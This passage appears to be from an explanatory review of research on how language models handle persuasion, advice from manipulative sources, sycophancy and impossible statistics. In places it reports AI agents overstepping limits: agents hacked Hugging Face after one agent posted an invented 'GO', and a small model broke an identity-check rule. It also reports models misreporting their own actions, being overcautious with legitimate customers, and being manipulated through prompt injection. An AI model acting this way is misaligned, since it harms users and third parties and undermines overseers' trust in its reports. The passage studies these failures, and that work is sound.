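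Wu and colleagues then gave ten models the credit card, house and prescription problems from Oktar and colleagues' experiments. The models rated the offer from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations of speaker and payment. The table shows how closely these ratings correlated with people's ratings, and with those of a rational listener who weighs the speaker's benevolence against the payment. The researchers calculated the rational listener's ratings from each model's own opinions of how much the speaker cared and how much the payment mattered.

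| Model | Match with people | Match with a rational listener |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Three small models | 0.27 to 0.70 | 0.29 to 0.61 |

The four large models without special training in reasoning matched people very closely, even more closely than the rational listener did. They may have picked up some human habits that the formula leaves out.

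Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, did worse. DeepSeek-R1 matched the rational listener fairly well (0.79) when the researchers described the model itself as the buyer, but not at all (−0.14) when a user described the offer and asked for its opinion. This is worrying because people mostly use models as assistants. But the researchers limited reasoning models to 750 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have cut some of their reasoning short, since such models often need more.

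These problems also made the speaker's motive easy to notice. Each question stated who was speaking and how much they would earn, and the model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, where little else changed. The results show that large models adjust trust appropriately for a motive once someone has pointed it out. The experiments with people had the same limitation.

### Real advertisements

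Motives are harder to pick out in ordinary text. In their last experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored messages from YouTube videos and removed the product names. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B how good each product was, how much the sponsorship benefited the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers. They put each question in a separate conversation. If a model allows for motives, its answer about the product should depend on its other two answers roughly as the rational listener's would.

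The language models' responses hardly matched the rational listener's. Across 12 combinations of model and wording, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. When the researchers added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlation rose in all 12 combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in eight, but the highest correlation was still only 0.31.

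The other content in the messages may have distracted the models. Even with the reminder, in 10 of 12 comparisons the match was closer for the shortest quarter of messages than for the longest. In the other two, it was practically zero for both.

The low correlations probably exaggerate the failure, however. In the credit card problem, both the speaker's closeness and the size of the bonus varied widely. On YouTube, nearly every speaker was a stranger paid by a sponsor. Motives that vary so little can't explain much of the difference between products, even in a careful judge's ratings. The products also differed in ways unrelated to motives. Wu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same messages, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

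The models in these experiments all date from early 2025 or before, and current models are far more capable. Newer studies have tested more recent models and asked them to carry out tasks as well as make judgments.

### Acting on advice

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson and colleagues describe how one agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

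Robinson and colleagues studied this kind of influence in October 2026 with six recent models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked as an agent on three kinds of task:

- In web navigation, the agent followed links between websites to find a safe download of a video game. The researchers built these tasks from real websites, some of which carried viruses.
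- In online buying, it chose the best of four listings for the same kind of item. One of them was a real scam.
- In merging code, it chose which of four proposed changes to add to a program. Only one fixed a security flaw safely.

Another model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser and sent the agent a message before each decision. The researchers gave the adviser the best answer and instructed it either to help the agent or to mislead it. They told the agent only that the messages were suggestions from an external adviser. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, averaged over the six models.

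| Task | No adviser | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online buying (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Merging code (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

A harmful adviser reduced success by about 41 percentage points on average, and a helpful one raised it by about 20. In online buying, agents with a harmful adviser succeeded slightly less often than the 25% expected from picking listings at random. Models that did well on a task without an adviser were not clearly better at resisting bad advice about it.

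One of the buying tasks resembles the experiments on phantom costs. The harmful adviser recommended a 1969 convertible at about half the price of similar cars and presented the low price as a saving. The helpful adviser recommended a different car and warned the agent to be careful because the convertible was so cheap.

Following advice as readily as these agents did can still be sensible if most advisers are helpful. An agent succeeds 91% of the time with a helpful adviser, 31% with a harmful one and 71% with none, so listening is better only when more than about two thirds of advisers are helpful. This threshold assumes that all failures are equally bad, and it is higher if a virus does more harm than a missed download.

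Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to 0% in web navigation when it had a harmful adviser, but only from 70% to 60% in merging code. In online buying, it did worse with a helpful adviser (60%) than with none (70%). The figures for single models are rough, since there were only four web navigation tasks and each counts for 25 percentage points. The average fall is more reliable because it appeared in all three kinds of task and for all six models. In another test, with ten box-pushing puzzles, a harmful adviser reduced success by 20 percentage points on average, though it did not hurt Qwen3.8-27B or Claude Opus 4.8.

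The adviser in the experiment also always knew the best answer. Outside the experiment, an enemy may not know which of four code changes is safe, and a friend is sometimes wrong, so an agent that trusts everyone would gain less from friends and might lose less to some enemies.

Robinson and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so their results can't show that models are easier to mislead than we are. *SusBench* (2025) compared the two on a different kind of manipulation. It added dark patterns, which are designs that trick users into doing things they did not intend, to 55 real shopping and service websites, then tested five agents on 313 tasks and ran a study with 29 people. In this setting, models seem to share people's weaknesses. Both the agents and the people were especially likely to fall for boxes that were already ticked, misleading wording and hidden information, and both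 resisted more obvious tricks.

Robinson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Meincke, Cialdini and others as evidence that classic persuasion techniques make models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse.

### Models and the four-card problem

If Cosmides is right that people have a special procedure for catching cheats, models may have learned something similar from human writing. Several studies have given models the four-card problem. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that early models, like people, did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

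*Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) came closer to Cosmides's experiments by using social rules, such as that anyone who drives must have a licence. The models tested were small even for that time, and they solved about 30% of these problems, compared with about 70% for people and 17% for guessing. When the researchers swapped the two halves of a social rule, the models did worse, as people did in Cosmides's experiment. But the lower score could mean either that the models were checking for cheats or that the swapped problems were just harder for them.

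More recent models do much better. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 80 problems about what someone must or must not do, and 80 about arbitrary pairings such as numbers and letters. All nine did better on the problems about conduct, by 5 to 41 percentage points. gpt-oss-120b got all of the conduct problems right, and 70% of the arbitrary ones.

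However, these rules do not involve cheating, in which someone takes a benefit without meeting its conditions. One requires a nurse to wear gloves if blood is spilled, and another requires a guard to unlock a door if it is sunny. The results fit Cheng and Holyoak's idea that people have a general understanding of permissions and duties at least as well as they fit Cosmides's theory. Abe and colleagues also note that the models' training data may have included problems of this type.

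A sound test would keep the rule the same and change only whether someone would gain by breaking it, as Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby did with the volunteers at the school. It would need models that still make mistakes, because if a model solves every version, the test can't show whether the possibility of cheating makes the problem easier. Even then, a model that finds a possible cheat when a question asks for one might not notice one while buying a car.

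### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

An agent might follow a harmful adviser because it can't tell that the advice is bad, or because it can tell but doesn't act on that knowledge. To try to separate these explanations, Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the adviser's recommended action from −1 (most harmful) to 1 (most helpful). The average rating was −0.47 when the adviser was harmful and 0.54 when it was helpful, and all six models rated the two differently. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models can evaluate advice but are too trusting to do so unprompted, and propose a "vigilance harness" that makes an agent's decisions depend on such ratings.

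This goes a little beyond the evidence. The agents rated an action, not the adviser's motives, so they may have recognised a dangerous link without realising that someone wanted them to click on it. The ratings are also averages, so they don't show whether an individual agent followed the same advice it had rated badly. And asking for a rating may prompt an agent to make a check it would not otherwise have made.

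The effect of a warning also suggests that the models had some unused ability. When the models were warned that the adviser might be manipulative, success with a harmful adviser rose by 18 points. But success with a helpful adviser fell by 16 points, so much of the improvement probably came from accepting less advice of any kind. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), instructions to avoid dark patterns had a limited effect too, making agents only about 32% less susceptible on average.

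An experiment about statistics gives clearer evidence that models don't always use what they know. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source supported its estimate with impossible statistics. For example, it claimed that a study of 2,400 customers had measured a rate of 75%, with a margin of error from 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many customers, the range should be about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times the width claimed.

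When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, they mostly did not challenge it. The researchers could read the reasoning of five models, and it contained doubts about the figures in only 12–29% of cases. Even in those cases, the models endorsed the source about half the time or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the range as suspicious and then decided to give the source significant weight.

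Pradhan and Goley measured each source's influence with a version of the weight of advice, where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following that source completely. They also tried adding a checklist of the exact errors to look for to the instructions. The table gives a source's average weight when no other source agreed with it.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
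|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions produce only blanket scepticism, since the models that came to trust impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures look somewhat more encouraging, because the checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid ones. But writing such a checklist requires knowing the error in advance, and a general instruction to evaluate all sources critically made almost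 no difference.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of two of the models. When the claim stood alone, they could tell from this activity whether the statistics were possible, but when it was part of the conversation, they did barely better than chance. "Unused knowledge" may therefore be slightly misleading. The model seems able to work out that the numbers are wrong, but it may never do so during the conversation, in which case it has no knowledge to ignore. The researchers acknowledge that their method could have missed a more complicated signal. The same could be true of motives, though the experiment concerns only the content of a message.

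In other cases, models don't know which sources are reliable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading claims from sources of varying reliability. The size of the change had almost no correlation with the source's actual reliability (0.089) and a moderate correlation with the models' own opinions of the source (0.46). So the models partly acted on their opinions, but those opinions were often wrong. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at allowing for the source's reliability.

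Some models follow a source even when told how unreliable it is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or the same kind of hint from the user's friend or dog. The professor's hints influenced the models most, but the dog's influenced them about as much as the friend's.

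The researchers then told two of the models how often the source was right. Suppose a question has four options, and the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

r / ((1 − r) / 3)

At r = 70% this is 7, and at r = 25% it is 1, so a source that is right a quarter of the time should have no influence. At r = 0 it is 0, so a source that is always wrong should rule its answer out. But both models became considerably more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the source was right 25% of the time or never. They also moved slightly toward answers from a source described as malicious, and warnings reduced the effect of a hint without removing it. When a hint said an answer was wrong, the models moved away from that answer, so they could follow a direct statement.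 But they did not infer that an answer suggested by an always-wrong source must be wrong. These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

A model's statements about a source do not reliably predict how the model will act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a knowing–doing gap and warns that a model may answer moral questions well and still behave badly as an agent. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint decision had little relation to how far they had compromised. A model whose opinions of a salesman match people's on a questionnaire about credit cards could still follow the salesman's advice when it has money to spend.

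Researchers have suggested several causes. Robinson and colleagues suspect post-training, because rewarding a model for satisfying users could teach it to trust whoever is speaking, as seems to happen in sycophancy. Pradhan and Goley also point to the text models learn from. Published statistics nearly always add up, so a model gains little from checking them and can rely on whether a passage sounds scientific. In the models they examined, post-training strengthened this reliance without teaching the models to check the numbers.

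Guo and colleagues showed that rewards can have such an effect. They trained a small network on invented questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one useless, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow the useless source too, though less than the informative one. They could not check whether this had happened to the real models they tested, because they lacked the details of how developers had trained those models.

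## Whether resistant models tell good reasons from bad

Researchers suspect that post-training makes models too trusting, and the symptom they have studied most is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The usual test is to tell a model that its correct answer is wrong and count how often it gives in. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) ran a similar test on recent models, using engineering problems about the forces in a structure. A student showed the model correct work and claimed it was wrong. Of the problems each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct work on 1.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.5%.

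A model that approved every solution, right or wrong, would get a perfect score on this test. So a model that gives in less often may be better at telling good reasons from bad, or it may just be more resistant to both.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) counts stubbornness as a separate failure. In its hardest questions, a user insists on one answer and a passage supports another, so the model's reply shows whether it followed the user, followed the passage or kept its original answer. But the passages are deliberately false, so a model that keeps a true answer counts as stubborn even though it may have been right to distrust the passage. Measuring discernment requires comparing how a model responds to true and false corrections.

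### Right users and wrong users

Nardine Basta and colleagues made this comparison in *Correction or Manipulation?*. They asked seven models questions about law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way four times, then chose up to 150 it had got right and up to 150 it had got wrong. A simulated user pressed for a wrong answer where the model had been right, and for the right answer where it had been wrong. Since the user gave no reasons, a model could tell a good correction from a bad one only by working through the question again.

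The table shows what happened when the user simply disagreed, up to three times. As before, d' measures discernment, and a negative c means the model yields easily.

| Model | Gave in to a wrong user | Gave in to a right user | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 |
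| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | – | – |

The models ranked similarly under the other kinds of pressure. The two GPT-6 models had a d' between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama gave in 96–100% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, which is too close to 100% to estimate either measure reliably. When the user only asked it to double-check, Llama changed just 4% of its correct answers, so it was responding to the disagreement rather than to the chance to reconsider.

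The GPT-6 models were therefore better than the others at telling good reasons from bad, but they were also less likely to change their answers. When a user who was right simply disagreed, these models left more than half of their mistakes uncorrected.

How much this reluctance costs depends on how often users are right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule. Let a be the share of disputes in which the model's first answer is right, k the chance that it abandons a right answer, and r the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Disagreement changes the share of right answers by

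(1 − a) × r − a × k

which is above zero when a < r / (r + k). On the figures in the table, GPT-6 Luna benefits from users' disagreement unless it was right at first in more than 92% of disputes. For Ministral 3B, the limit is 55%. But if users are right in more than about 62% of disputes, Ministral 3B will end up with the right answer more often than GPT-6 Luna, because it accepts nearly every correction.

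One weakness of the comparison is that the right and wrong users argued about different questions. The questions a model got wrong were probably harder, and it may have been less sure of those answers even though it gave them four times. If it simply gives in more when it is unsure, it will seem to tell good reasons from bad. Giving in more when unsure is sensible, but a manipulator could exploit it by choosing topics the model is unsure about. Basta and colleagues could not check this by asking the models how confident they were, because most of the ratings fell between 83 and 99 out of 100 even when the model was wrong. Each model also had its own set of questions, so some differences between models may come from the questions.

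Models' measured sycophancy also depends on how the user phrases a message. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which it changed substantially when users asked a question instead of making an assertion.

### What makes models give in

In some conversations, the user claimed that a named textbook supported the suggested answer but didn't report what it said. This made five of the seven models more willing to yield and four less discerning. DeepSeek gave in to 55% of wrong users who only disagreed and 97% of those who cited a book. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 4% and 14%.

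The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real ones would have had an extra clue that the user was right, which makes the loss of discernment more striking. But the study doesn't show how models would respond to a real book cited for a wrong answer, which a manipulator could easily do.

Stronger wording made little difference. Some users, for example, began by saying they worked in the field and ended by claiming to be among its recognised authorities. Only Ministral 14B gave in more as the wording grew stronger, and the GPT-6 models gave in less. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right, models were most likely to give in at the first attempt.

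Repetition had a larger effect on the GPT-6 models. When the user repeated the same sentence up to five times, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 25% of wrong users and 83% of right ones. Its d' hardly changed, at 1.61, but its c fell from 0.92 to −0.13, so it yielded more easily without getting worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Repetition has a similar effect when people judge statements. Part of the increase in yielding may be because the user had five attempts instead of three.

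Agreement among several speakers can be harder to resist. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 by showing them answers from six simulated colleagues, who also gave no reasons. The table compares the results when the colleagues disagreed with one another and when they all gave the same answer.

| | Colleagues disagreed | Colleagues agreed |
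|---|---|---|
| Model abandoned a right answer | 15.6% | 62.9% (all colleagues wrong) |
| Model repaired a wrong answer | 32.7% | 51.5% (all colleagues right) |

Models were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one when a unanimous group disagreed with them. Qu and colleagues suggest that agreement within the group can lower a model's confidence in its answer without helping it solve a problem that is too hard for it. Labelling some group members as team leaders or research directors also influenced the models, though less than agreement did.

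Models don't always reliably report that a user influenced them. Basta and colleagues asked each model afterwards whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually said it had, but Ministral 8B said it hadn't in 30.5% of the cases where it had dropped a correct answer because of the user's word alone. These figures are rough, because people who classified a sample of the replies often disagreed with one another, and some models misunderstood which message the question referred to.

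### When a rule replaces judgement

Giving in on a quiz answer is less serious than giving in on an action, such as handing over a customer's account. In a second experiment, the same seven models worked as customer-service agents. They were instructed to change an account's email address only if a system message showed that the customer had passed an identity check. Some customers had passed the check and others had not, but both groups applied the same kinds of pressure.

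Five models never broke the rule in 960 conversations each, and they served at least 98% of the customers who had passed. DeepSeek was one of them, and so was Llama, which had dropped almost every correct answer in the first experiment. So a model's tendency to give in on answers did not predict whether it would break the rule.

This is good news for anyone who deploys such agents, but it is weak evidence that the agents can tell good reasons from bad. They did not have to judge the customer, because they were instructed to trust the system message, which stated what to do. An agent choosing a used car on the advice of someone with a hidden aim, as in Robinson and colleagues' experiments, has no such message. The customer experiment also covered only one type of request.

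The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B changed the address without a valid check in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely did so, but it refused half of the customers who had passed the check and falsely told another fifth that it had changed the address. Counting only broken rules would miss these failures and make the model seem fairly safe.

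### Telling models to demand evidence

Basta and colleagues also tried to make models more discerning with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It tells the model to recheck its answer when the user insists, repeats a claim or claims expertise, but to change the answer only if a fact or an argument holds up. If the user gives no reason, the model should ask for one. The table compares this instruction with a short warning not to simply agree with the user, in conversations where the user claimed expertise.

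| Model | Instruction | Gave in to a wrong user | Gave in to a right user | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| | Warning | 4% | 49% | 1.68 | 0.88 |
| | Demand evidence | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97% | 99% | – | – |
| | Warning | 79% | 97% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| | Demand evidence | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
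| | Warning | 65% | 85% | 0.62 | −0.70 |
| | Demand evidence | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

With the longer instruction, Llama gave in to 11% of wrong users instead of 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of good corrections instead of 99%. Its d', a measure of how well it told good corrections from bad, was about the same as with the short warning, so the longer instruction had only made it harder to persuade. GPT-6 Luna also became harder to persuade without becoming clearly more discerning. The only improvement in discernment that held up against both the short warning and no instruction was in Llama's response to citations.

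However, this was a somewhat unfair test of the instruction. None of the users offered evidence, including those who were right, so a model that demanded it would probably refuse nearly everyone. The model could ask for a reason, but the simulated user never answered. A fairer test would include users who give sound arguments and users who give false ones.

Changing a model's internal activity directly has caused a similar problem. Lee compared a small model's activity when it kept a correct answer and when it abandoned one, then added the difference while the model was answering. The model stopped abandoning correct answers, which it had done 6.1% of the time, but it also corrected wrong ones less often, 1.5% of the time instead of 13.8%. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) pushed another small model toward disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with both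 of two opposite opinions, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats", its agreement fell by 89%. But it also became 14% less likely to agree with established facts, such as that the Earth is round.

Letting models write longer replies worked better. Lee gave small models multiple-choice questions and then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-4B. The last column is calculated from the other two by counting a corrected mistake as a hit and an abandoned right answer as a false alarm.

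| Longest reply allowed | Abandoned a right answer | Repaired a wrong answer | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 0.22 |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 0.93 |

With the longer limit, the model abandoned slightly more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Some apparent poor discernment may therefore come from tests that cut models off before they finish reconsidering the question. But extra thinking does not always help. When Qu and colleagues asked their models to reflect before settling on an answer, the models became less likely to change it at all.

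### Good methods and impossible numbers

These experiments test whether models can recognise a right answer when nobody gives a reason for it. Pradhan and Goley tested whether models can judge the reasons given for an answer. They used workplace conversations in which an analyst often disagrees with three other sources, and varied how the analyst supports the claim.

Their version of the weight of advice, which they call the source preference index, is

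index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

Suppose the analyst says that a company keeps 75% of its customers, and three other sources report 45%, 48% and 45%, for an average of 46%. If the model answers 65%, the index is (65 − 46) / (75 − 46), or about 0.66. The model's answer is about two thirds of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure.

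When the analyst gave only a number, the models mostly followed the other sources. Describing a suitable method greatly increased the analyst's influence, while technical jargon that didn't suit the task added very little, so the models were judging something about the quality of the reason. Adding valid statistics to the suitable method increased the analyst's influence further, but adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase. For example, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.50 to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. A careful reader would have given the impossible statistics no extra weight and would probably have trusted the analyst less.

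That average covers three problems of very different difficulty. In the customer problem, every model nearly always caught the absurdly narrow margin of error described earlier when it reviewed the claim alone. In the public health problem, two measurements matched more closely than such noisy data allow, and five of the six models usually noticed. In the marketing problem, the analyst tested an advertising campaign by dividing 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways to do this, so the test could not produce a probability below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, yet the analyst reported 0.00003. The models identified this flaw at most 23% of the time, so most models gave weight to the impossible figure because they did not know it was impossible.

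The other two problems also gave different results. The table shows how much of the four sources' total influence on the model came from the analyst. If all four counted equally, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Model | Customers: method only | Customers: valid statistics | Customers: impossible statistics | Health: method only | Health: valid statistics | Health: impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
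| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the customer problem, the impossible margin of error gave the analyst almost no extra influence over Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. These models seem to have ignored the figure without holding it against the analyst. In the health problem, all six models gave the analyst more influence with impossible statistics than with valid ones, probably because a closer match looks like better evidence if you don't check whether it is possible. The conclusion that models treat impossible statistics like valid ones is therefore inaccurate, since some models did better than that in the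 customer problem and all six did worse in the health problem.

The models treated the analyst as credible and were not just drawn toward the precise number. When the researchers asked them to name the source they would rely on most, without giving an estimate, they chose the analyst 76–100% of the time if the analyst's statistics were impossible, compared with 7–36% if the analyst gave only a bare number.

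Some conversations also hinted that a source had a conflict of interest, such as an analyst who had found the company under discussion. These hints changed the index by only about 0.02 on average, while describing the method and giving valid statistics changed it by about 0.45. But the hints were indirect and could concern any of three sources, so distrust of one source may have offset distrust of another.

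### Why a checklist is not enough

The earlier finding about internal activity came from probes, simple programs that learn to predict something from a model's activity. The researchers trained each probe on conversations about one subject and tested it on another, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Probes for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while probes for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. While reading a conversation, these models seem to register whether an analysis sounds appropriate but seem to have no general signal for whether its numbers can be true. A probe trained and tested only on the customer problem could detect the impossible margin in OLMo almost perfectly, though it may only have detected unusual digits such as 74.97.

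When asked to review single claims, all six models criticised every valid claim as well as the flawed ones. A model that finds fault with everything when asked to look for faults will probably discount good evidence along with bad. This helps explain why the checklist of errors worked so unevenly, and why it also reduced the trust that Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 placed in valid statistics.

A shorter instruction, to check that each source's statistics were consistent, was more selective for Opus. It lowered the index by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid. Sonnet became no more discerning, as its index fell by 0.15 and 0.17 respectively. So an instruction can make some models more discerning, but none of those tested did so reliably across models.

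Post-training also didn't teach OLMo to check the numbers. For each of four stages, the table shows how much less influence the analyst had when the method was unsuitable or the statistics were impossible.

| Stage of post-training | Fall in index for an unsuitable method | Fall in index for impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preferences between answers | 0.39 | 0.02 |
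| Rewards for checkable answers | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| More such rewards | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Pradhan and Goley point out that a model trained with rewards for checkable answers reasons from the numbers it is given and does not have to question them. This may also be why turning reasoning on or off made little difference in the four models that allowed it, although longer replies helped in Lee's experiments. A model can find the right answer by reworking a multiple-choice question, but reasoning at length from a false figure may only make it more confident in that figure.

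Every conversation had the same four roles and ended with a request for a single number, so we don't know whether the results hold in less orderly settings. An agent doing real work might be able to recalculate the margin of error or ask the analyst to explain it. The findings about internal activity come from only two models, and newer models may check numbers more often.

### The same split in people

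People's judgements of news also depend on both their discernment and their general level of doubt. Pfänder and Altay found that people are fairly good at telling true news from false and lean slightly toward doubt. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, add a third factor, people's tendency to accept news that suits their views.

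Researchers disagree about whether training improves discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, or only adds doubt. Much of the argument concerns *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach people how misinformation works. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that in all but two cases the game increased doubt without improving discernment. In one study with more than 14,000 players, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations and doubt by 0.40. A newer test with Indian headlines found no improvement in discernment.

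Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind consistently improved discernment.

Feedback may matter more than the game. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* reports that adding feedback exercises to *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, significantly improved discernment compared with playing the games alone. People improved mainly at recognising real news, which a general warning to be suspicious probably would not teach.

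## Whether such defences can be trained or built into language models

Feedback exercises helped people tell true news from false, and researchers hope that training can do something similar for models. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) try to train a model to change its answer when it should and otherwise keep it. Robinson and colleagues instead put the defence in the software around the model. Their agents had followed harmful advice that they could rate as harmful when asked, so the researchers built a system that keeps the adviser's words from reaching the step that chooses an action.

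The case for a defence outside the model is that a model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as a single stream of text, and must separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material the model will process, so that the model treats it as an instruction.

Real websites already try to manipulate AI agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found a fake software documentation site designed to get coding agents to pay for a bogus licence. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site using 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

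### How rewards can teach agreement

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, a scoring program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the model learns to produce answers that score highly. If people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them over correct ones, the model can learn to agree with them.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and people choose the answer that agrees with it 55% of the time. In the standard formula, the agreeing answer's score is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing by

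e^(0.2 / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to agree or disagree at first and β is 0.1, it will end up agreeing 88% of the time. A slight preference among the people has become a strong habit in the model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more sycophantic, and notes that sycophancy often increases after training on preferences. Researchers disagree about the cause, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests. But if rewards can teach a model to agree too readily, changing them might teach it to judge when to agree.

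### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had two small models debate trivia questions with known answers. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies. Some tried to persuade through logic, emotion or credibility, and others followed instructions to be receptive or resistant. Each reply led to further replies, so the debate branched like a tree. The researchers then scored every reply:

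score = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of the replies that follow directly from it

A reply that just says "I disagree" can score well if it leads the debate back to the right answer. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. They used a balanced mix of pairs in which the better reply resisted and pairs in which it gave way. For comparison, they trained other versions on only one kind of pair.

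In half of the test questions, the model had the right answer and its opponent argued for a wrong one, and in the other half the reverse was true.

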